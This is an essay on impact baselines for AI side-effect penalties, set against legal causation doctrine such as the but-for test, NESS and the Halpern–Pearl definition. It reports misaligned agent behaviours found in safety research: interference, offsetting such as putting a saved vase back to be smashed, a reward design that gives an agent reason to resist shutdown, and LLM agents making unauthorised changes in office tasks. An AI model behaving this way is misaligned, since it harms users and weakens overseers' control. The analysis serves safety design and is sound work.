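# Legal causation, omissions and counterfactuals as a model for AI impact baselines

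## What an impact baseline is and why the law might supply one

An impact baseline is the state of the world, or the course of events, against which designers measure the effects of an AI agent. They need one because the goals they give an agent can leave out harm they would want it to avoid. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores outcomes, and the agent learns whatever behaviour scores best. Someone who wants a robot to carry a box across a room will reward the arrival of the box. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot loses no reward by walking into it, because the reward function doesn't account for vases. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this example and that of an agent that must remove a computer virus without needlessly deleting files.

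The designer could list everything the agent must leave alone. That can work in a narrow setting, but an ordinary house contains too many things to list. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty for changing things. Such a penalty needs a baseline to measure change from. A broken vase counts against the agent only if the vase would otherwise be whole, so someone has to define what would otherwise have happened.

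### The penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most of the proposals. In slightly simplified form:

R(s) = R_task(s) − λ·d(s, b)

The current state of the world is s, and R(s) is the reward the agent receives for it. R_task(s) is the part of that reward the designer wrote for the job, such as a point for delivering the box. The baseline b is another state of the world, usually an imagined one. The function d measures the distance between the actual state and the baseline as a single number, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily that distance counts against the task reward.

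The formula can do without a list of intended effects because of λ. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. Breaking eggs and breaking the vase are both irreversible, so the agent is penalized for both. Walking round the vase takes a little extra time, whereas refusing to break eggs loses the whole reward for the omelette. With a suitable λ, the agent breaks the eggs and spares the vase.

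The choice of d also matters. A crude measure captures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so it penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose "relative reachability", which averages, over all possible states, how much harder each is to reach from the current state than from the baseline state. A later alternative, attainable utility preservation, compares how well the agent could pursue a range of arbitrary goals from the current state and the baseline state. Designers can pair any of these measures with any baseline, and the two faults that matter most here, interference and offsetting, come from the baseline.

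### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

The simplest candidate is the starting-state baseline, which is the world as it was when the agent was switched on. It works well where only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world to show what happens when other things change too. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish one square along after every action the agent takes, and a hungry customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to get to a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. If the customer eats the sushi, the world has irreversibly departed from its starting state and the agent incurs the penalty. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt. This is interference, in which an agent stops changes it did not cause because they count as departures from the baseline.

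If the belt carried a vase instead of sushi, and the vase would break on reaching the end, the starting-state baseline would give the agent the same reason to lift it off. Most owners would want the agent to do so. But because the calculation is the same in both cases, it doesn't distinguish saving a vase from taking away someone's lunch.

The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing from the start. It solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten in that world too and the agent gets no penalty for the meal. But it fails in the vase case, where the designer rewards the agent for taking the vase off the belt. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put the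 vase back on the belt to be smashed. This is called offsetting, which means that an agent undoes effects of its own earlier actions to move back towards the baseline.

"Doing nothing" can mean two things. Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed the comparison in 2017, meant a world where nobody ever turns the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues mean a world where the agent is present and always takes a "no-op", an action with the same effect as being off for that step. Lindner and colleagues point out that these worlds can differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

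The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and co-authors introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The baseline includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing for one more step leaves it off the belt, so the baseline contains an intact vase and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it takes the action that causes it.

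The drawback is that this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent places a vase on a moving belt, then by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would follow from the action and from inaction if the agent stayed idle afterward, and compares those two futures rather than the present states. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. This fix is only partial, because once the agent has been penalized, it has no further reason to take the vase off again.

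Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and distance measure on a simple learning agent in these toy worlds. The starting-state baseline produced interference. The initial inaction baseline produced offsetting where the penalty for moving the vase was above zero. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility. They presented the result as a proof of concept and described avoiding these behaviours as a bare minimum.

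By 2020 Krakovna had come to doubt that offsetting is always a fault. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted under the forum name Vika (2020), Krakovna argued that an agent which opens a door to go shopping ought to close it again, and that the stepwise inaction baseline gives it no reason to. Krakovna proposed returning to the initial inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the results people want. For example, an agent that earns a point for every moment the vase is intact will not smash it. Lindner and colleagues list three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is protecting. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason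 to resist being switched off.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that no baseline is best in every case because each rests on a different assumption about how the world already serves the goals that the agent's designers failed to write down. The starting-state baseline assumes that things are already arranged well. Initial inaction assumes that processes under way at the start will arrange them well if left alone. Stepwise inaction assumes that other people and processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. The first assumption fails in the sushi case and the second fails in the vase case, so neither of those baselines handles both.

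### Which baselines researchers use now

The three baselines date from 2017 to 2021. In papers from 2025 and 2026, the usual comparison is still some version of doing nothing, though authors now use it for more than the original penalty.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses stepwise inaction as its baseline for the usual reasons. A starting-state baseline would penalize the agent for changes it did not make, and an initial-inaction baseline could penalize it repeatedly for a single act. The paper's simulated world comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one layout, a vat with a person inside stood on the agent's shortest route. An agent with no penalty accidentally freed the person 98.7% of the time by smashing through the vat. With the side-effect penalty added, it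 avoided breaking the vat and rescued the person only 0.3% of the time. Only a separate reward for improving the other person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. The baseline worked as intended in keeping the agent from breaking things, but it gave the agent no reason to help.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), which concerns agents that accept correction and shutdown, also measures impact against a "do nothing" action. The agent cannot take this action, which is used only for comparison and is defined as leaving the world exactly as it is. That definition is harmless in a one-round game, but in a world with moving belts, a baseline in which nothing moves would bring interference back.

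The older idea of a world without the agent is now also used to measure how well a system performs. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use "baseline value" for the value people would get with no agent deployed, which separates beneficial from detrimental performance. A robot that knocks over a vase performs below the baseline but doesn't cause a catastrophe, so they add a second and usually far lower reference point, the value of a history unrelated to anything people want. They grade disasters by how far performance drops from the baseline value towards this lower point. In their worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the lower point is zero. About 4.1 of the 7.8 reflects how good the world already is when the agent arrives. The remaining 3.7 comes from later improvements that people would make by themselves, which a comparison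 with a frozen starting state would miss.

Some papers compare an action with a named alternative rather than with doing nothing. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise a medical decision by the share of patients who would do worse under it than under a reference treatment, which the designer fixes in advance or takes from an existing policy. For a surgeon, the natural comparison is often medication, and doing nothing may not be an option. Formal definitions of harm call such a reference the default action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), on pricing the risks of AI agents, defines an action as having side effects if it changes designated outside systems, such as ledgers or production software, relative to a null action or one that the contract identifies as the no-op, and if the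 agent cannot cheaply reverse the change.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that, for agents built on language models, which send emails and edit records, researchers have mostly studied side effects when evaluating finished systems. These evaluations often use a comparison other than an impact baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks. A program extracted every change an agent made, replayed the changes on the task's initial state, and flagged any that the user had not authorised. It found such changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. An agent fails this test if it forwards one of two identically titled emails without asking which the user meant, even if it guesses right. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised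 and does not estimate harm. It also covers only changes. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that evaluations of this kind treat reading a file as at worst a wasted step, although a read can itself prevent the agent from doing something it needs to do later.

At least four baselines for an agent's impact are now in use: what would have happened if the agent had been absent, what would have happened if it had done nothing, what would have happened if it had taken a chosen alternative action, and what the user allowed. Only the last openly depends on what the agent was entitled to do.

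### Two questions in court

Naiff and Goel (2023) remark in *Low-impact agency* that, given centuries of writing on causes and counterfactuals, no one should expect a "default world" to be easy to define. Some of the most practical thinking on the subject comes from judges, who have to reach a decision.

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, while criminal law lets the state punish offenders. In both, a person is usually responsible for a harm only if they caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, which covers the Anglo-American tradition, describes a dispute about the purpose of this requirement. One view is that it serves justice, because people who culpably cause harm should repair it or be punished. The other, held by legal economists, is that liability for past acts is a way to influence future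 ones.

The standard inquiry has two stages. The first concerns cause in fact, and the dominant test for it is the but-for test, which is whether the victim would have suffered this harm but for what the defendant did. If the harm would have happened anyway, the defendant is normally not liable for it. A great many conditions pass this test. According to the encyclopedia, timber in Scotland and the obesity of Henry VIII were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few people would list either among its causes.

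The second stage, proximate cause, shortens the list by limiting which consequences of a factual cause count as the actor's legal responsibility. For example, if a man stabs a woman and she dies because her religious convictions lead her to refuse treatment, knowing that the refusal will kill her, the stabbing is clearly a factual cause, since she would be alive without it. Whether the man legally caused her death depends on the second stage. Proximate cause has no precise definition. Lawyers say that it must not be too remote, that the harm must have been foreseeable, or that the connection must not be a coincidence, and they often treat these as one idea. They also disagree about whether the second stage is about causation at all or is a policy judgement described in causal terms.

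Like an impact baseline, the legal test excludes whatever the actor did not bring about. The starting-state baseline is an exception, because it counts every change since the start against the agent, whatever the cause. The initial inaction baseline applies a but-for test to everything the agent has done, while the stepwise version applies one to a single act, which is closer to what courts do. The second legal stage has no obvious counterpart in the formula. Perhaps the closest is Naiff and Goel's view that an agent should weigh only the effects it can predict, because almost any movement will eventually change a great deal through its influence on the weather.

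For every doctrine, it matters that a court judges a single past event, whereas an impact baseline guides choices in advance. The court knows that somebody suffered harm and roughly how, and it works backwards from there. The agent has to apply the comparison to each action it considers, and it will pick whichever action the comparison penalizes least. Offsetting shows how much this difference can matter. As a verdict after the fact, the initial inaction baseline gets the vase right: without the agent the vase would have broken, so its survival is the agent's doing. The problem arises only when the agent is rewarded for keeping its own effects small. The legal economists' view narrows the gap somewhat, since people also adjust their conduct to the liability they expect. But people respond to a court's ruling with their own sense of what the rule is for, which an agent given only the formula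 lacks.

### What happens by default, or what should happen

In the comments under Krakovna's 2020 post, Adam Shimi raised a basic doubt about the comparison. Shimi wrote that the baseline is what should happen in some of the post's examples but what should not happen in others, as when a car will kill a pedestrian if it keeps going. Shimi asked whether an impact measure should put a value on the baseline and encourage the agent to depart from a bad one.

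Krakovna answered that a baseline describes "what happens by default", not what should happen, and serves to screen out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each new environment, which impact measures are largely meant to avoid. Shimi replied that killing someone by not acting feels different from not killing someone by not acting. Krakovna responded that if nobody deploys the agent and a person dies in the meantime, the death is not the agent's responsibility or part of its impact. Krakovna suggested that some of the intuition comes from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain without it. Turner asked Shimi how to know what should happen, but also suggested training a simpler policy to stand in for inaction, saying this would help to encode "what should happen normally".

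Krakovna's position is attractive because, if designers can describe the default without deciding what ought to happen, they can build a penalty before solving the much harder problem of writing down human values. Legal doctrine is a good place to test whether they can. Whoever applies the but-for test must choose what to put in place of the act they imagine away, even though the test looks purely factual. When the complaint is that a person did nothing, courts normally impose liability only if that person had a duty to act, which is a judgement about what should have happened.

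## The but-for test and the world it compares against

To apply the but-for test, a judge removes the defendant's conduct from what happened and works out how events would then have gone. That imagined course of events is the comparison world. The conduct counts as a cause only if the harm does not occur in that world, however badly the defendant behaved.

The standard English example is a poisoning case, *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. On 1 January 1966, three night-watchmen went to a hospital in Chelsea, vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The casualty officer refused to examine them and sent them home. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died, and his widow sued for negligence (Wiss-Carline 2026). The court accepted that the hospital had owed him care and failed to give it. But she lost because the court found that, even if the hospital had admitted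 him, he would have died of the poison five hours later.

The hospital's fault was that it did nothing, so removing its conduct from the morning's events would have changed nothing. The court had to add the care that the hospital had a duty to give. Suppose that prompt treatment would have saved Mr Barnett. The hospital would then have caused his death on the court's comparison, but a comparison with a hospital that does nothing would still show no difference. An impact penalty measured against inaction makes the second comparison.

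### What goes in place of the deleted act

The gap is easier to overlook when the complaint is about an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver. A judge knows to remove the destruction, but could replace it in many ways. Heavy seas might wreck the life preserver instead, or the defendant might leave it alone, having already pushed the sailor overboard with nobody near enough to throw it. The test gives a definite answer only if the people applying it agree on which alternative is most like the real world.

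In practice, the choice is often between a world where the person does nothing and a world where the person does the same thing lawfully. The two can give different answers, as in the case of a speeding driver.

The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* gives the usual speed limit on British roads with street lights as 30 mph, or 20 mph in Wales. *Road Traffic Offence Information*, from the law firm Irwin Mitchell, lists the standard stopping distances. At 30 mph a car travels 9 metres while the driver reacts and 14 while braking, for a total of 23. At 50 mph it travels 15 and 38 metres, for a total of 53. Both sets of figures fit a reaction time of 0.67 seconds followed by steady braking at about 6.5 metres per second squared. The car's speed v after braking over a distance x can then be calculated from v² = u² − 2ax, where u is the speed before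 braking and a is the deceleration.

A driver is doing 50 mph in a 30 mph zone when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The car travels 15 metres before the driver brakes and another 10 under braking, and hits the pedestrian at about 43 mph. At 30 mph the car would have stopped 2 metres short of the pedestrian, and if the driver had stayed at home there would have been no collision. On either comparison, the driver's conduct caused the collision.

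If the pedestrian is instead 15 metres ahead, the speeding driver covers that distance before braking and hits the pedestrian at 50 mph. At the 30 mph limit, the driver would have travelled 9 metres while reacting, braked for 6, and hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph. The collision would still have happened at the speed limit, but not if the driver had stayed at home.

| Course of events | Pedestrian 25 m ahead | Pedestrian 15 m ahead | Nearest AI baseline |
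|---|---|---|---|
| What happened: driving at 50 mph | Hit at 43 mph | Hit at 50 mph | |
| No driving | No collision | No collision | Initial inaction |
| Driving at 30 mph | Car stops after 23 m | Hit at 23 mph | A chosen alternative action |
| Leaving the controls alone once the pedestrian appears | Hit at 50 mph | Hit at 50 mph | Stepwise inaction |

Courts have no equivalent of the last row, which assumes that the car holds its speed. For an agent that is already driving, doing nothing in place of its latest action means letting the car continue at the same speed, so a failure to brake has no impact against that baseline. An inaction rollout could detect the harm earlier, when the agent sped up, but only if the agent could predict the pedestrian at that point.

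The verdict at 15 metres also depends on how we describe the harm. Driving too fast made no difference if the harm is the collision, but probably made a large difference if the harm is the pedestrian's injuries, since a car at 50 mph carries nearly five times the energy it carries at 23 mph. In the penalty formula, we make this choice when we define the distance measure d, which may register only that a collision took place or also how bad it was.

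"Driving lawfully" also leaves open how fast and how alert the driver in the comparison world is, so somebody has to decide both. *Stopping distances*, from the road safety charity Brake, reports a review by the research body TRL that put the average reaction time at 1.5 seconds. That adds 11 metres to the stopping distance at 30 mph, for a total of 34, so an average driver at the 30 mph limit would also have hit the pedestrian at 25 metres. On a Welsh street with the usual 20 mph limit, a driver with the standard reaction time would stop in 12 metres and miss the pedestrian in both cases. The Highway Code also says that the limit is a maximum, and that drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

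### The wrongful part of the conduct

American scholars have disagreed about which comparison to use. Robert Keeton and Leon Green favoured testing the whole of what the defendant did, such as driving, and dealing with the results through later limits on liability. Wright (2001), a law professor, objects in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that this makes the causal question almost trivial. He says the courts have clearly rejected this approach and require the claimant to show that the wrongful aspect of the conduct, such as the excess speed, contributed to the injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the courts as less consistent, only occasionally letting a defendant off because the harm didn't depend on the culpable aspect of the act.

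*Berry v. Sugar Notch*, a Pennsylvania case of 1899, shows how hard it can be to isolate that aspect. A tree blew down onto a moving streetcar, and the motorman sued the borough. The borough argued that he had been speeding and would not have been under the tree at a lawful speed. This was true as a simple but-for claim, but the court ruled for the motorman. According to the encyclopedia, any other speed, faster or slower, would also have avoided the tree, so the accident depended on his exact speed and not on whether it was over the limit.

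That explanation is open to doubt, because any lawful speed would still have saved him. Wright recounts that H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose *Causation in the Law* is the classic work on the subject, at first denied that speed was a cause in such cases. After criticism from the philosopher John Mackie, they conceded that it was, but moved their objection to the second legal stage, arguing that falling trees have too little to do with the risks that make speeding negligent.

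The speeding example has the same difficulty, because it assumed that the lawful driver reaches the same spot at the same moment. If the driver had kept to 30 mph over the previous 300 metres, the car would have been 120 metres further back when the pedestrian stepped out, and the gap would have been 135 metres instead of 15. On that comparison, speeding would be a but-for cause of almost any collision involving a car that had been speeding, including those that no careful driver could have avoided from the same position. To test whether the speed was dangerous, a judge has to substitute the lawful speed for the actual one from the moment the danger appears. Choosing between the initial and the stepwise inaction baseline likewise means choosing when the imagined history diverges from the real one.

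### Proving what would have happened

Even when everyone agrees on the replacement, they may not know what would have followed from it. In *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad* (1920), a barge captain who could not swim fell into the water. His wife ran to fetch a line, but he had disappeared by the time she came back. The barge carried no life preservers. An appeal court overturned the verdict against the railroad because nothing showed that a life preserver would have saved him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this depends on whether anyone would have thought to use it, thrown it in time, and got it close enough for him to reach.

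A court can settle such a case without knowing the answer, because the claimant has to prove causation and loses if the evidence is insufficient. An impact penalty has no such rule and needs a number for every action. The obvious way to get one is to average over the futures the agent predicts, but this amounts to a different legal test. The encyclopedia describes some courts, particularly in criminal cases, as in effect asking whether the defendant's act was necessary for the harm to be as likely as it was. Averaging counts withholding a life preserver that would save one sailor in five as a fifth of a death every time, whereas the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" counts it as nothing.

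### Where the victim would have been

A court that finds for the claimant uses a comparison world again to set compensation. In *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company* (1880), Lord Blackburn said that compensation should aim to put injured people in the position they would have been in without the wrong. This can differ a good deal from their position before it. If a careless driver puts a trainee on £25,000 a year in hospital for a year just as she was about to start a job at £40,000, her lost earnings are £40,000. If the injury were permanent but an existing illness would have ended her career after two years anyway, she would lose two years of earnings rather than thirty.

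Damages law therefore rejects the starting-state baseline for much the same reason as the designers who abandoned it. A comparison with the day before the accident would make the driver pay for the illness and would leave out the new job. But the rule doesn't settle whether to use one of the inaction baselines or a lawful alternative, because "without the wrong" doesn't specify what the driver would have done instead.

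### When each of several causes is enough

The but-for test works worst in cases of overdetermination, where a harm has two or more causes, each enough to produce it alone. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires joined and destroyed the claimant's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the test, applied literally, implies that neither caused the loss. Wright pairs this case with *Corey v. Havener* (1902), in which two noisy motorcycles passed on either side of a wagon and the horse bolted. Courts have refused to conclude that nobody caused the harm in such cases.

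Pre-emption is a variant in which one sufficient cause takes effect before another. Suppose one fire burns a house down and a second reaches the site an hour later. The house would still have burned if either fire alone had been absent, so under the but-for test neither counts as a cause, again. In this case, though, almost everyone agrees that the first fire destroyed the house and the second did not.

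Harm can also come from many people who each contribute a little. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the land downstream useless. Each discharge was too small to do any damage alone, and presumably the land would have been just as useless with twenty-five. The court held that every discharge was a cause.

One repair is to describe the harm more precisely, as the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of a criminal statute, does. The house might have burned without the defendant's fire, but not at that minute and in that way. But almost everything affects the exact way in which something happens. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, imagine a pedestrian walking near a shooting, whose body exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the bullet. The victim would not have died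 in precisely the same way without that pedestrian. Similarly, a very fine distance measure would penalize an AI agent for every trivial change.

A more useful refinement considers timing. According to the encyclopedia, some courts require a cause to make the harm happen earlier. The first fire meets this requirement because it destroys the house an hour early, but the late fire does not. This resolves most cases of pre-emption, but not cases where fires merge.

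The but-for test is harder to apply to omissions. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a rental company had failed to repair a car's brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to use them. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the accident on its own, and the court held that the company's failure was not a cause. In Hart and Honoré's example, by contrast, two men each have a duty to turn off one of two safety switches, and a fire will start unless both are off. Neither man turns off his switch, and to most people both omissions seem to be causes.

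Wright explains the difference by the order in which the parts operate. Brakes work only after someone presses the pedal, so the driver's omission stops the sequence before the company's can matter, whereas neither switch depends on the other. David Fischer, another torts scholar, thinks that the facts don't settle such cases and that judges decide them on policy. The encyclopedia reports that courts mostly impose no liability when each of several omissions would have been enough, even if every person had a duty to act, and it holds that one omission cannot pre-empt another. Wright's account fits most of the decisions, but he admits that his first version seemed to work just as well with the two omissions swapped.

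### The NESS test

Wright's general answer to these cases is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". He developed it from Hart and Honoré's work. Applying it takes three steps:

1. List the conditions that actually existed before the harm.
2. Look for a set of them that was enough to produce the harm. Every link in the usual causal story has to have been present on the occasion, including the last ones.
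3. Remove the condition under examination from that set. If what remains is no longer enough, the condition was a cause.

In the case of the merging fires, one set of conditions includes the first fire, oxygen, dry fuel along the fire's path, no downpour, and the fire's arrival while the house was standing, but leaves out the second fire. This set is enough to burn the house, but it isn't enough without the first fire, so the first fire was a cause. The same reasoning with the fires swapped shows that the second fire was a cause too.

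If the second fire came an hour late, the house was no longer standing when it arrived. Any set of conditions that relies on that fire to destroy the house therefore lacks a required element and was not sufficient, so the late fire was not a cause.

The same reasoning applies to the mills. Suppose it took fifteen discharges to ruin the land. Any mill together with fourteen others would be enough, but those fourteen alone would not, so each of the twenty-six mills was a cause. The NESS test gives the same answer as the but-for test when a harm has only one sufficient set, or when the condition is a necessary member of every sufficient set.

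The procedure depends heavily on the word "enough", and Fumerton and Kress raise several objections to it. If "enough" means that the laws of nature guarantee the result, the test works only in a world where such guarantees exist. They imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years decays. It explodes after five minutes and destroys a house. Nothing beforehand made the explosion certain, so planting the bomb belongs to no sufficient set, yet the person who planted it obviously destroyed the house. The but-for test gets this case right. But both tests fail if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb timed to explode ten minutes later, so combining them doesn't help.

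Their most damaging example has two collapsed bridges on one river. A ship heading upstream stops at the first and never reaches the second. Wright counts only the first collapse as a cause of the delay. But the second bridge was down, the ship was downstream of it, and there was no other route. These facts guarantee that the ship could not reach port, so the second collapse is also a necessary element of a sufficient set. To exclude it, Wright has to take "sufficient" to mean causally sufficient, not merely sufficient under the laws of nature, which makes his definition of causation circular.

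Wright accepts both critics' point that the stronger notion is needed. He answers that the whole causal sequence must have taken place, and no ship ever arrived at the second bridge. This gives the right result, but the test is still circular, since someone must already know what counts as a causal sequence. That may be acceptable for a court. Fumerton and Kress themselves allow that a circular test can still be valuable in law, and judges and juries already know how fires and bridges work. A program has that knowledge only if someone supplies it.

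Another complaint is that the test counts far too many things as causes. If a switchman fails to pull a lever and two trains collide, his failure passes the test. But so does Bill Gates's absence, because the collision wouldn't have happened if Gates had been there to remind the switchman. Fumerton and Kress don't regard this as fatal, because lawyers consider only wrongful conduct and then apply the limits of proximate cause. An impact measure with neither filter would have no way to exclude Gates's absence.

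### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl put a definition of actual causation in a form that a program can run. It applies to a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each showing how its value depends on the others. One can override an equation, set a variable by hand, and recompute everything downstream. In the modified version that Halpern published in 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

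- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There is another value x′ and a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that φ does not occur when X takes the value x′ and every variable in W stays at its actual value.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

X can stand for several variables at once. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. The contingency clause allows W to be non-empty, so one can hold part of the real history fixed while changing the rest.

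F1 and F2 equal 1 if the respective fires occur, and H equals 1 if the house burns, which happens whenever F1 = 1 or F2 = 1. Both fires occur and merge, so AC1 holds. If only F1 is set to 0, the second fire still burns the house, even with F2 held at its actual value of 1, so AC2 fails for the first fire alone. If F1 and F2 are both set to 0, the house survives, so AC2 holds for the pair. AC3 also holds because neither fire satisfies AC2 alone. The cause is therefore the pair, and each fire is part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions let W take certain values that it did not actually have. Under those versions, F2 could be set to 0, and the house would then burn only if the first fire occurred. This made the first fire a cause by itself, and the same reasoning applied to the second.

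If one fire arrives after the other, the model needs two more variables, A1 and A2, for whether each fire reaches a standing house. A1 equals F1. A2 equals 1 only if the second fire occurs and the first has not already arrived. In fact A1 = 1 and A2 = 0. Without the first fire, the second would normally reach the house and burn it. But AC2 permits holding A2 at its actual value of 0, and then the house survives, so the first fire is a cause. Removing the second fire leaves A1 at 1, and the house burns whatever is held fixed, so the second fire is not a cause. Definitions of path-specific harm also hold some routes fixed.

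The result depends on which variables the model includes. The original model has no arrival variables, so it can't distinguish a late fire from a merging one. It is fair to require that a good model include whatever distinguishes the cases, but the modeller then has to know which fire caused the damage before using the definition to confirm it. This resembles the circularity in the NESS test.

A more awkward objection is that people can judge causation differently in two cases with identical equations. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and the man survives because nobody had poisoned it. He survives if there is an antidote or if there is no poison, which has the same form as the equation for the fires. Yet few people would call the antidote a cause of his survival. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock respond by ranking possible worlds from more to less normal and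 giving little weight to comparisons that need an abnormal one, such as a world with a poisoner in it. Their "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. The definition can then separate the cases, but it needs a norm as well as the equations to do so.

### A court that insists on but-for

Some courts have kept the but-for test despite these alternatives, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) shows why. Joshua Banka died in April 2010 after a binge that included marijuana, stolen oxycodone, and heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of twenty years for a dealer if death "results from" use of the drug. Two experts testified that heroin had contributed to the death along with other drugs in Banka's body. Neither could say that he would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been much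 less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage was sentenced to twenty years.

The Supreme Court reversed that conviction. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, read "results from" in its ordinary sense, as but-for causation, and gave an example from baseball. A 1–0 victory results from the team's one home run, but nobody would say that a 5–2 victory resulted from an early home run the team would have won without. The government wanted the law to cover any drug that contributed to a fatal mixture. The Court replied that this was too uncertain for criminal law, because no one could say how large the contribution had to be, and whether it was enough to make death 50 per cent more likely, or 15, or 5.

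The decision is a limited model for AI in two ways. First, the Court did not decide how to treat independently sufficient causes, such as a simultaneous stabbing and shooting that would each have killed the victim, because no expert thought the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Second, the but-for test governed only the additional punishment for Banka's death. Burrage was still guilty of distributing heroin, an offence that does not require a death. An agent restrained only by an impact penalty has no separate rule prohibiting its conduct.

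The opinion also describes a way to soften the test without giving it up. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a discrimination case, the justices shifted the burden of proof to the employer once an employee showed that discrimination had played a substantial part in a decision. The employer then had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. A designer could similarly give an agent no credit for "it would have happened anyway" unless that prediction is very secure. This would help in cases like *Grimstad*, where the facts are uncertain, but not with the merging fires, where the house would clearly have burned anyway.

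### Harm that another agent would have done

A penalty of the form λ·d(s, b) has the same problem that the but-for test has with the fires. Suppose two copies of an AI agent send a command to delete the same database at the same moment, and either command is enough. The inaction baseline for the first copy is a world in which it does nothing and the second copy acts, so the database is deleted there too. The deletion therefore adds nothing to the distance between the actual state and the baseline, or to the penalty. The same holds for the second copy, so by this measure neither copy had any impact on the database.

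Adding more copies or dividing the harm more finely doesn't change the result. If twenty-six agents each draw a little from a shared account and fifteen withdrawals are enough to empty it, none of them is penalized for emptying it. If one copy deletes the database a minute before another would have, the inaction rollout differs from what happened for one minute.

The zero has some justification, because if one copy's restraint would save nothing, a penalty makes it give up useful work for no benefit. But this argument takes the other copies' behaviour as given, whereas the designer decides how to train all of them. Copies that share their training will tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so the relevant alternative for the designer is a world in which they all hold back and the database survives.

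That points to deleting the whole group's conduct at once. A leading American treatise, *Prosser and Keeton on Torts*, proposed that when several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause, but testing each person alone would clear them all, each is a cause. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Burrage* that no judicial opinion had approved that wording when the treatise appeared in 1984. Wright adds that testing people as a group cannot separate those who contributed from those whom someone else pre-empted. Applied to agents, the rule could treat a copy as a cause even if its command arrived after the database was gone.

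The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids that mistake and allows for degrees of responsibility. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 to measure responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would turn the condition into a but-for cause. For two simultaneous deletions, k is 1 and each copy's share is one half. For the twenty-six agents, eleven others would have to hold back before any single withdrawal mattered, so each has a share of one twelfth. These shares add up to more than two, so they don't divide the harm among the agents, but no contributor gets zero. This measure requires a causal model that includes the other agents, which is much more than a simulation of this agent standing idle.

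The designer must still decide whose conduct to remove from the baseline. Wright reports that courts generally excuse a defendant who proves that an innocent, independent cause would have produced the same injury, but not one who can only point to another wrongdoer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts are stricter and almost always impose liability even when the other sufficient cause was natural. Under Wright's version, a baseline would include floods and rust but exclude other agents' misconduct. It would therefore include the customer who eats the sushi but exclude a second robot about to smash the vase. A physical description of these two events would not show that one is permissible and the other wrong.

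## Making matters worse and failing to help

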